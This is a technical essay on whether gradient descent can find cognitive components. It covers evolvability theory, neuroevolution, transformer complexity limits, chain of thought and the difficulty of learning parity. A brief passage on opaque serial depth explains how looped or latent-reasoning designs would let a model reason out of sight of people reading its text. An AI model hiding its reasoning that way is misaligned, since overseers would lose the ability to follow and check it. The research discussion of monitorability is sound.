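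Feldman's equivalence holds under many changes to Valiant's assumptions. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends it to ideal functions that change over time. In *Robustness of Evolvability*, Feldman showed that evolution's power depends mainly on how fitness is measured. If organisms can give graded responses and fitness depends on the squared error, evolution becomes exactly as powerful as the general statistical query model. Almost all of this work is mathematical, and simulations of the model, such as *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), are recent.

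Feldman and Valiant's theory in *The Learning Power of Evolution* gives no support to the idea that evolution's spectacular results come from "some mystical extra power." But their theorem covers only a single stage of evolution, with a single ideal function. Valiant thinks real evolution went through a long series of stages, with the functions that evolved in one stage serving as new variables in the next. Such a series can build circuits of any complexity, as long as every layer is useful on its own.

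Avida's populations failed to meet that condition when only EQU was rewarded. The condition also means that much of evolution's success may come from the order in which problems happened to arise in the environment, and the model doesn't include an estimate of how often a good order occurs. Valiant leaves open whether biological evolution is stronger than his model in some other way, although he conjectures that a PAC learner could match it.

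Valiant argues that if a single stage of evolution can find only limited functions, evolved systems must consist of many small modules. This is a reason to expect an evolved mind to have separate components, but the theory doesn't identify them.

### What a gradient adds

Gradient descent has more in common with Valiant's organisms than one might expect. Suppose that training minimises half the average squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(r-f)^2]$, where $r$ is now the network's output. The slope for a single weight $w$ is

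$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial w}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial w}\right]$$

The target $f$ appears only in the last term, which measures the correlation between $f$ and that weight's effect on the output. The learner therefore gets information about the target only through correlations, as in Feldman's theorem.

Gradient descent and evolution differ mainly in how many correlations they measure per step. One gradient calculation gives a separate correlation for every weight, so a network with a billion weights gets a billion at once, while evolution gets one for each mutant it tests. This makes gradient descent vastly faster, but as long as the correlations are noisy averages, it still can't learn a class of functions that statistical-query algorithms can't learn.

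In practice, training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), by Abbe and colleagues, compares this kind of training with PAC learning and statistical-query (SQ) learning. Stochastic gradient descent may escape the limits of statistical queries because an update from one example can depend on every detail of that example. In principle, someone could design a network whose updates store examples in its weights and then run any learning algorithm on them. Large batches make this harder. In a batch of a thousand, each example contributes a thousandth of the gradient, so the arithmetic must be precise enough to distinguish that contribution. An ordinary network with random starting weights has no mechanism for doing this, so it may be limited to learning from averages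 even though stochastic gradient descent in general is not.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on the same network. Neuroevolution here means changing the weights at random and keeping or rejecting each change based on how it affects the loss. They proved that, for very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaging over many runs cancels the noise and leaves plain gradient descent. In simulations, they saw the same correspondence with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

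A small mutation affects the loss only through the part that points up or down the slope. If the search keeps the mutations that lower the loss, their downhill parts add up, while their sideways parts point in random directions. Within one run, though, the sideways parts are much larger than the downhill parts. If a mutation shifts each of a million weights by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ and lowers the loss, it moves the network about $0.8\sigma$ downhill on average and about $1{,}000\sigma$ sideways.

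When both searches make small changes to the weights of a fixed network, they move in the same direction but need very different amounts of compute. If gradient descent misses a component because no small change leads towards it, small random mutations will usually miss it too, although their noise might sometimes carry a network over a low barrier. This equivalence does not extend to large mutations, to populations that mix their genes or to insertions like Avida's, which change the size of the program. It also does not apply directly to animal evolution, because animal genes do not contain a list of the brain's weights.

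### Genomes, code and culture

The human genome has about three billion letters, which can hold at most around 750 megabytes of information. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't specify their strengths one by one. Evolution shaped the rules by which a brain grows and learns, and much of the remaining detail comes from experience.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to comparing evolution with training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares evolution to engineers, the genome to the code they write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. He thinks people are unlikely to create AGI through an automated search that does most of the design work and produces a finished intelligence that no longer needs the search.

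His argument depends on the claim that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rest on principles simple enough for people to work out. People invented all the familiar ones by ordinary engineering, much as the Wright brothers took ideas from birds without simulating the evolution of wings.

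If Byrnes is right, evolution's success in finding the human learning algorithm is poor evidence about what gradient descent will find. Scaling up would resemble giving an animal a bigger brain and a longer childhood without changing its innate learning rules, and a missing part of cognition might belong to those rules. Scale could still achieve a lot on this view. Byrnes regards GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as great evidence that a simple learning algorithm written by people can acquire a common-sense picture of the world.

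In-context learning blurs Byrnes's distinction, because training produced this way of learning and no engineer wrote it. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 learns in some sense as information passes through its layers, but he doubts that this is the right kind of learning for AGI. A person working on a hard problem changes what they know along the way, and their later thoughts depend on those changes. GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers. A model with a chain of thought can partly make up for this by writing down its conclusions and building on them. It is less clear whether notes in the input can replace changes to the weights over months of work on an unfamiliar subject.

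Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, attacks the analogy for a different reason. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly start growing much faster than training had been building them, as human abilities outpaced biological evolution. Pope thinks the human version happened because culture began to save some of what individuals learned. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. At two brain updates per second, an individual goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and evolution then makes a single update to the genes. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of the learning survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

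AI developers do not run a search that discards billions of learning steps for each step it keeps, so Pope thinks an AI has no such wasted learning to recover. His numbers are rough, and they assume that a brain update carries at least as much information as a round of selection. He also claims that human breadth came from the growth of shared knowledge, not from a small change to the brain's architecture. This claim matters more for the question of missing components. If it is right, part of what seems to be a component unique to human brains may be in the culture, and language models train on the written record of that culture.

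Pope concludes that if the mechanism behind the human jump is absent from AI development, forecasts of AI progress should not appeal to evolution at all. Anyone who accepts this can't cite evolution as a reason to expect that scaling will find missing components either, although it is still true that an unguided process produced them once.

Both writers compare training to a lifetime, but the comparison isn't exact. A newborn has a genome that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights in an architecture that people designed. Valiant remarked that the training data for an artificial cognitive system may have to cover what organisms learned through evolution as well as what they learn individually. Pretraining would then have to do some of the work of both evolution and individual learning. Gradient descent is most likely to find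 the components that humans learn from experience, such as long division. If the genome supplies something that experience can't, training has to find it from other evidence or engineers have to build it in.

### Feedback on a life and feedback on a token

Benson-Tilsen also points out that evolution selects on how a whole life turns out, while training scores short tasks. A tendency to explore may leave an animal with less food today but save its life in a drought ten years later, and its number of offspring reflects both effects. In pretraining, a rule of thumb that improves the next prediction lowers the loss immediately. One could infer that gradient descent favours narrow heuristics where evolution favoured general algorithms.

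The objective determines how long a stretch of behavior each piece of feedback covers, and either search method can use a short or a long one. Someone could evolve a network to predict the next token, and Whitelam and colleagues' finding suggests that small mutations would produce much the same result as gradient descent. Developers can also use gradient descent to train a model on tasks that last for days. A single score at the end then gives little guidance about which of thousands of actions helped, but evolution has an extreme form of the same problem, because a life contains millions of decisions and produces only one count of offspring.

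Evolution's feedback on whole lives has not reliably produced general algorithms. Nematodes have been under selection for as long as our ancestors and still manage with a few hundred neurons. Short tasks can also reward general methods if there are enough different ones. For example, a story introduces characters who appear nowhere else, and a manual defines its own terms. A model that learns from the earlier part of such a text will predict the later part better, so an objective that scores one token at a time can still favour in-context learning.

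The case for expecting gradient descent to find heuristics is stronger when it rests on the limits each search works under. A genome is small, which favours one rule that works in many situations over a separate rule for each. A large network has billions of weights, and gradient descent can tune every one of them, so the network has room for a great many special rules. But it has less time to work on a problem, because a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, whereas an animal can think for minutes.

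These economies also underlie an argument that gradient descent does not select for inner search, a procedure inside the network that generates possible plans, evaluates them and picks the best. Gradient descent rewards low loss from a fixed amount of computation, and search uses most of its computation on options it then discards. Looking three moves ahead in a game with 30 legal moves each turn means considering 27,000 sequences. A network could use the same units to recognise good moves at sight. Those who expect training to produce search often point out that it is compact, since a short procedure can handle a huge range of situations, but gradient descent gives little reward for compactness.

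This makes extensive search within one forward pass less likely, but it doesn't rule out search in general. Pattern recognition breaks down in unfamiliar positions, where a little search may lower the loss more than another thousand patterns would. A network could also use its heuristics to pick two or three promising moves and search only those. Chain of thought also loosens the limit on time, because a model can write out several approaches and drop the ones that fail. Reinforcement learning will strengthen this habit if it leads to correct answers. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that has to answer immediately.

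### Two ways of drawing a skull

Researchers have few cases where evolution and gradient descent produced networks that do the same thing, which would let them compare the networks' internal workings. Some come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took the coordinates of a point and output its colour. Visitors chose the variants they liked from a set, and the site mutated those networks to make the next set. The results included a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

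In 2025 Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. These networks produced matching outputs from different internal representations. Each unit's output across the whole picture can be viewed as a picture, which shows what the unit contributes. In the evolved skull network, the units had captured regularities such as the symmetry of the face, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Changing weights in the trained network mostly warped the skull in ways that didn't correspond to any of its features.

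The researchers call this second pattern a fractured entangled representation. The network handles one regularity separately in several places and mixes features that should be independent. The researchers hypothesise that large models may have the same defect, and that it may make them worse at generalising, doing creative work and learning new things. If so, a network could pass every test for a component and still lack an organisation that would let further learning build on it.

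The skull example is weak evidence about large models. Each trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so using one rule for both halves of a face had no benefit. A language model's training data contains the same regularity in thousands of different contexts. Picbreeder's visitors also tended to keep breeding from pictures whose variants were interesting, which favoured networks in which one mutation changes one meaningful feature.

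The evolved and trained networks also differed in more than the search method. The evolved networks began small and gained parts over many generations, without a final picture as a target. The trained networks had their full structure from the start and were trained to reproduce the finished skull. Since small mutations and gradient descent behave so similarly on a fixed task, these different histories are more likely to explain the symmetry inside the evolved networks than the difference between mutations and gradients. Researchers could test this by training a growing network on the series of pictures that led to the skull, in order. If the symmetry then appeared inside the network, the sequence of targets would be the cause, as the simpler rewards were in Avida.

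## What a network can compute in principle

Gradient descent can find a component only if some setting of the weights produces it. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and theorists know a good deal about what transformers can compute. What a transformer can compute depends on whether it has to answer immediately or can write other text first.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

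A transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token of its input. In every layer, attention brings information from other tokens' vectors into each vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. In a language model, attention reaches only the current token and earlier ones. A layer handles all the tokens at once, which makes transformers fast to train on parallel hardware. But a step that needs the result of another step must happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits the length of a chain of dependent steps. Wider layers do more work in parallel but don't lengthen that chain.

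Suppose the input is a row of numbered boxes, each containing the number of an earlier box. Box 12 contains 9, box 9 contains 7, box 7 contains 4, box 4 contains 2 and box 2 contains 1. The input ends with the question of which box you reach if you start at box 12 and follow the numbers for five steps. If each layer can do one lookup, a three-layer network gets from 12 to 9, then to 7, then to 4, and has no layers left for the last two steps.

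A faster method doubles the length of the jumps with each layer. While the first layer looks up 9 for the question, it can also copy the contents of box 7 into the vector for box 9. That vector then holds 4, the number of the box two steps after box 9. In the same way, the vector for box 4 comes to hold 1. The second layer copies that 1 into the vector for box 9, which now holds the number of the box four steps after box 9. The third layer copies the 1 to the question, and the network has covered five steps. Three layers can cover up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 steps, and twenty layers can cover more than a million.

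Any fixed number of layers still limits how long a chain this method can follow. But a real model with dozens of layers could follow any chain that fits in its input, if training finds the method. Limited depth matters more for problems without such a shortcut.

### The class TC⁰

Theorists prove general limits on transformers by comparing them with logic circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. These are different from the groups of units, also called circuits, that training produces. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer answering in one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰.

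A problem is in TC⁰ if logic circuits of fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and the circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let the circuits count and take averages, as attention does. Multiplying and sorting numbers are in TC⁰. The proof replaces each operation in the transformer with a small logic circuit of fixed depth and joins these circuits together. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

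Theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain the problem of deciding, from a list of one-way streets, whether you can drive from one place to another. The boxes are a special case in which only one street leaves each place. Nobody has proved that the street problem lies outside TC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is even an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats the theorem as evidence, rather than proof, that a transformer can't decide directly whether two points in a network are connected.

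The theorem also assumes that, for an input of $n$ tokens, each number inside the network has at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits. For a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and 20 bits are enough to write down the position of any token. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this assumption realistic because actual models use 16 or 32 bits, far too few to pack a long input into one vector. With infinite precision, a single number could hold a computer's entire memory, and earlier theorists had shown that transformers could then carry out any computation. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough input, and it can compute only what is in AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks majority gates. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, found that the TC⁰ limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond anything practical, so it does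 not depend on the exact choice of $\log n$.

The theorem is about exact answers on inputs of every length. It doesn't rule out a network that handles all street maps of a practical size, or one that is usually right. The boxes show that a modest number of layers can do a lot.

Planning may be harder to fit into a few sequential steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a result about choosing the best actions when their outcomes are partly random. A computer can do this in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, logic circuits can't do it if their depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

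Scaling up models has only modestly increased their depth, the number of operations they perform one after another in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. The bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, which is only 2.6 times as high for 27 times the parameters. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth has grown slowly across openly available models, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect a general tradeoff, because the parallelism that makes huge training runs possible also keeps the computation shallow.

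### Writing as a way to compute

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because every written token starts a new pass at the first layer. In the box example, the model can write 9, then 7, 4, 2 and 1, with a single lookup for each. A chain of a thousand boxes takes a thousand such tokens but no extra layers.

How much power this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that, for an input of length $n$, about $\log n$ tokens add very little. With a number of tokens proportional to $n$, a transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and switches between a fixed set of states. If the number of tokens can grow as any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time,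 and with no limit on tokens they can carry out any computation.

The proofs have the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote in one step, which way the head moved and what state the machine entered. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so it works out the symbol under the head from these records. It adds up the past moves to find the head's position, then finds the last step at which the head was there and looks up what the machine wrote. For example, if the moves so far are right, right and left, the head is one square to the right of its start, and the symbol there is the one the machine wrote on its second step.

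Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how the network rescales its vectors. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof covers networks that use softmax attention, the kind in real models, and can write without limit. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that fixed-precision networks that write $T$ tokens can compute the output of any logic circuit with $T$ gates.

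A polynomial number of steps can still be too many to run in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the street problem needs a number of tokens that grows like $n^2$, so an input of 10,000 tokens could require around 100 million. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* makes the same point with an imaginary industry that sorts lists by inserting one item at a time. A sceptic keeps naming a list too long to sort, and is wrong every time because the method works for any length. The sceptic should have objected to the number of steps instead, since sorting a billion items this way takes on the order of 10¹⁸, while a better algorithm needs about 3 × 10¹⁰.

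### How much gets through a token

A common objection is that a token carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector that produced it may contain thousands of numbers. On this view, a model loses nearly all of its work after each token and has to start again.

Later passes can use intermediate results from earlier tokens, because attention gives them access to the vectors at those tokens as well as to the tokens themselves. If the network computes a result in layer 10 while processing one token, layers 11 and up can use it at every later token without the model outputting it as text.

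These stored vectors add a lot of memory, but they do not lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because information still moves only upwards through the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a transformer can pass information from later layers back to earlier ones only through its chain of thought. If a pass ends with a 500-bit result and the next stage needs all of it at the first layer, the model has to write at least about 30 tokens.

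So the objection is right about speed, but the bottleneck does not restrict which problems a model can solve. A model can imitate a Turing machine despite the bottleneck, because each token records only a state, a symbol and a move. The bottleneck would matter most if some component of cognition depended on repeatedly revising a large mental state that is hard to put into words.

Engineers could also remove it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing an output. These can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Sheffield and colleagues list several other designs that feed internal vectors back to the start. They want developers to report using such designs, because people could no longer follow the model's reasoning by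 reading its text.

### Possible weights and reachable weights

The proofs support the LessWrong commenter's claim that a language model with a chain of thought is a general-purpose computer, apart from the finite memory that limits every real computer. For any task a computer could do with a practical amount of compute, the dispute is therefore about whether training can find a way to do it.

Proofs that a network can act as a universal computer make the sceptic's claim harder to prove, but they give little reason to expect training to succeed. The theorists chose the weights by hand, and the proofs don't show that gradient descent would find them. Even if it did, the network would still need a program for forming new concepts.

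Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue. Demski, who also works on AI safety, initially put the chance that AI would be improving itself rapidly and without limit by 2029 at about 50%. Benson-Tilsen thought the current approach was very unlikely to produce AGI by 2030.

Benson-Tilsen argued that what matters is which algorithms developers' particular training methods can reach. He expected the objection that a big enough network has the important algorithms somewhere among its possible circuits, and replied that nobody is running "an argmax over literally all circuits of size k", which would mean checking every circuit of a given size and keeping the best. Similarly, he said that knowing AGI will be a computer program is real progress for someone who has never heard of programs, but leaves almost everything about the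 program undecided.

He also doubted that the training data contain the algorithms. Apart from a few writers such as the mathematicians George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, people who make discoveries rarely describe how they think. They publish the cleaned-up result and leave out the false starts and the ideas they dropped within a second. They also can't observe much of their own thinking, so they couldn't write it down.

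Demski accepted that he had to defend both parts of the claim that the algorithms "have to be available for selection, and selected for", although an algorithm that the network can represent easily needs less support from the data. He thought this was probably the crux for both of them. He also granted that scaling up by a few orders of magnitude would not make a model predict authors by simulating their brains, and that even an enormous transformer would fail to match parentheses nested beyond some depth. The limit on parentheses applies to a single pass, because a model can keep a running count by writing it down. Demski claimed only that transformers can equal people's fast pattern recognition, and that slower reasoning can be built out of that.

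As evidence, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some transformers reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Demski had once thought that transformers needed so much data because they couldn't represent human concepts and had to memorise many cases instead. If that were true, the BabyLM models should have failed. He also cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write its code. Neither result impressed Benson-Tilsen. GPT-2 was a weak model, and in his view the experiment showed a model labelling concepts it already had, which is much easier than forming a new one.

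Benson-Tilsen is right that the existence of suitable weights tells us very little about whether training will find them. His argument about the data is weaker, because training on a text can favour an algorithm that the text doesn't describe. A list of multiplication problems with their answers does not explain how to multiply, but a network that has learned the method will predict new answers better than one that has memorised old ones. The same could be true of proofs that leave out their authors' false starts. Reinforcement learning can also reward a way of reasoning that appears in no text, as long as the model sometimes uses it.

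Demski's examples show that training reaches some general abilities. Benson-Tilsen could accept this and still doubt that it reaches the ones that matter. By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 to about 30%. Neither had a way to tell in advance whether training would find a given algorithm. In the multiplication example, whether training finds the method depends on whether a network with only part of it predicts the answers a little better than a network with none of it.

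## Functions that training misses without intermediate steps

A network that can work out only the last digit of a product already predicts the answers to multiplication problems a little better than one that knows nothing, so training can build on that partial skill. In a parity problem, the input is a row of bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is whether the number of ones among certain relevant bits is odd. The learner sees all the bits and the right answer for each example, but has to find out which bits are relevant, and knowing only some of them doesn't improve its predictions. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare the problem to a light bulb and a row of switches, some of which always toggle the bulb while the others do nothing.

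Suppose the answer depends on 10 of 50 bits and a learner has found nine of them. The tenth bit is 1 half the time, and a 1 reverses the answer, so the learner still gets only half its guesses right. In Valiant's model, by contrast, an organism that had to check three conditions benefited from each one it found.

### Easy to represent, hard to find

A very small network can compute parity. Let $s$ be the number of ones among three relevant bits. Then

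$$s - 2\max(0,\,s-1) + 2\max(0,\,s-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as $s$ goes from 0 to 3, which is the parity. Each of the three terms takes one unit, and ten relevant bits take ten units. The relevant bits feed into these units with a weight of 1 and the other bits with a weight of 0, so the hard part is finding out which bits should get which weight.

If $k$ of the $n$ bits are relevant, the number of possible choices is

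$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

For 2 relevant bits among 50, that is 1,225. For 10 among 50 it is about 10¹⁰.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed why the gradient gives so little help in choosing among the candidates. With squared error, the target affects the slope for a weight only through its correlation with that weight's effect on the output. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated with each other. If the weight's effect has an average square of 1, its squared correlations with all the candidates can add up to at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 add up to 1. With $N$ candidates, the average squared correlation is therefore at most $1/N$. Adding up all the weights gives the theorem:

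$$\text{average of } \|\nabla L_h(w) - \overline{\nabla L}(w)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{N}$$

Here $\nabla L_h(w)$ is the gradient when the target is candidate $h$, the bar marks the average over all candidates, and $G(w)$ measures how strongly the weights affect the output. The left side is the part of the gradient that depends on which candidate is the target.

With 1,225 candidates, a typical correlation is at most about 0.03. An average over $m$ random examples is off by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, so about a thousand examples are enough to detect a correlation of 0.03. With 10¹⁰ candidates, the correlation is about 0.00001, and detecting it takes around ten billion examples.

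Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors tested this on parities in which any subset of the bits could be relevant. Their network had ten units for each input bit, more than enough to represent the answer. Training got harder as the input grew, and at around 30 bits, where there are about a billion candidates, the network did no better than chance in a reasonable time. The theorem holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a deeper or wider network has the same problem. Training fails because the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are relevant. This differs from the obstruction that Cotra described, in which training gets stuck in bad local minima.

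Fifty random examples almost always contain enough information to identify the right candidate out of 10¹⁰, because each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A computer can find the right one quickly by treating each example as an equation and eliminating unknowns, as in school algebra. This method works only if all the answers are correct. If even a small share are wrong, researchers believe that any algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

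### What scale buys

Gradient descent does learn parity when only a few of the input bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four mattered. Every kind learned the task in at least some runs within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then dropped suddenly to zero.

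The network seems to progress gradually toward the answer while its error stays flat, rather than wandering at random until it hits it. Some quantities, such as the largest change in any weight, rose steadily during that time. In a million runs, none finished almost at once, as a random search sometimes would. Training restarted from the same initial weights but with different examples took about as long as before, so the time depended mostly on the starting point.

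The proposed explanation is a small difference in the gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits. In a single unit that starts with equal weights on all the bits, the gradient for a relevant bit depends on how the unit's on-off state correlates with the other $k-1$ relevant bits taken together. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on a correlation with $k+1$ bits taken together, which is weaker. The difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so for a fixed $k$ about $n^{k-1}$ examples are enough to detect it. Training strengthens the relevant weights slightly faster than the others, but the answers don't improve until the relevant weights are clearly larger.

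A network can therefore be making progress while its error curve is flat. This supports the LessWrong commenter's point that an obstruction is hard to tell from a function that training has not reached yet. But the training time needed grows very fast with the number of relevant bits, $k$. It was roughly $n$ to a power proportional to $k$ on small problems, and the exponent was higher on larger inputs. A lower bound of the same general form applies to every architecture when gradients are noisy.

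Edelman and colleagues express the lower bound as a trade between four resources. If gradient descent is to have a probability above $\delta$ of learning whichever parity it faces, then roughly

$$r \times T \times m \;>\; \frac{\delta}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of updates and $m$ the number of examples behind each gradient, apart from logarithmic factors. A developer can make up for less of one resource with more of another, or accept a lower chance of success. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that training will work.

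Processing an example takes a few operations per parameter, so the left side is roughly the compute spent on training. With 10 relevant bits among 50, the right side is at most five billion, which is very little compute. With 20 among 1,000, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ candidates, more than the number of operations in Cotra's evolution anchor. Scale helps less and less with such problems. Going from 10 to 11 relevant bits among 1,000 multiplies the candidates by 90, and going to 12 multiplies them by another 82. Nesov forecast a 2,500-fold increase in compute, which would be enough for one more relevant bit but not for two.

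Width helps by giving the network more chances to start with a unit connected to all the relevant bits. Suppose each unit begins with connections to $s$ of the $n$ input bits, chosen at random. The chance that these include all $k$ relevant bits is roughly $(s/n)^k$, and a unit that has them needs far fewer examples to learn which of its $s$ bits matter. With 4 relevant bits among 50 and $s = 10$, the exact chance is about 1 in 1,100. A network with 100 units has a 9% chance of containing such a unit, while one with 5,000 has a 99% chance.

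For an even number of relevant bits, and leaving out constants that depend on $k$ and a logarithmic factor, Edelman and colleagues proved that training succeeds with

$$\text{width} \approx \left(\frac{n}{s}\right)^{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{examples} \approx n^2\left(\frac{s}{k}\right)^{k-1}$$

If $s$ grows in proportion to $n$, the network can be narrow but needs around $n^{k+1}$ examples. If $s$ stays fixed, around $n^2$ examples are enough, but the width has to grow like $n^k$. In about 200,000 training runs with more ordinary settings, wider networks similarly succeeded on smaller datasets. Width matters most when data is scarce. When Barak and colleagues gave networks fresh examples at every step, extra width soon stopped speeding up learning.

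### Learning a function one piece at a time

Some functions that depend on just as many bits are much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure of this difference called the leap. Let each input bit $x_i$ be +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, so that the parity of several bits is their product. Any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of such products. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any single product introduces when the products are added one at a time, in the order that keeps this largest number as small as possible.

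For example, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has a leap of 4, because its only term introduces four variables at once. The function

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

depends on the same four variables but has a leap of 1. The network can pick up $x_1$ directly, since it correlates with the target. To a unit that ignores $x_1$, the product $x_1x_2$ looks like noise. Once the network responds to $x_1$, though, it needs only one more variable to capture that product, and so on up the staircase. The middle terms are stepping stones.

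For a function with leap $\ell$ that depends on only a few of its $n$ inputs, the three researchers conjecture that the total training time grows like

$$n^{\max(\ell,\,2)}$$

With 100 inputs, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 for the staircase and 100 million for the plain product of four variables. The paper proves a version for a limited class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. It also derives matching lower bounds for learners that, like Valiant's organisms, receive only correlations.

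In one experiment, the target function had 100 inputs and was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. Each product contained all the variables of the one before, so no step added more than five. A network with 300 units learned the products in order, and its error levelled off before each new drop. Without the three shorter products, the network would have had to find 14 variables at once instead of at most five, and the predicted training time would have risen from about 10¹⁰ to 10²⁸. The shorter products make the function easier to learn, even though they add terms, because learning each one identifies some of the variables in the next.

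### Supplying the missing steps

Few tasks come with such convenient extra terms, but a developer can often add intermediate targets. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks several small pictures, each containing a sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines that sloped one way was odd or even. They trained some networks only on the final answer and others also on the slope of each line. The networks trained on both learned much faster, and the gap grew quickly with the number of pictures, until the networks trained only on the final answer made no progress.

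A language model can also write the steps in its chain of thought, which researchers on this topic call a scratchpad. For parity, the steps can be a running total. The model writes the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. Each new result depends only on the previous result and the next relevant bit.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) generalise this with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together carry useful information about the answer, given how often each token occurs. For a parity of $k$ bits it is $k$, provided that no more than half of the input bits are relevant. Writing a running total lowers the degree to 2. They conjecture that a transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if the globality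 degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this obstacle the globality barrier.

Their main test gives the model a list of connections that form either one ring of $2n$ points or two rings of $n$ points each. The model has to say whether two marked points are on the same ring. Any $n-1$ connections look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7, and the difficulty also rose steeply with $n$ for models of 25 and 85 million parameters. The models could probably represent a solution, since the doubling method for following a chain of boxes covers seven steps in three layers. For a variant with three rings, the researchers proved that training fails, under technical assumptions that include noisy or imprecise gradients averaged over all the data.

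Their proof also covers a model that may write a scratchpad but gets no guidance on what to write. This limits what follows from the theorems about chain of thought, because a model with room for intermediate steps may still not learn which steps to write. The result applies to a model that starts with random weights. A pretrained language model can already break up a problem in many ways, but on a hard enough problem it may succeed too rarely to learn from the rewards.

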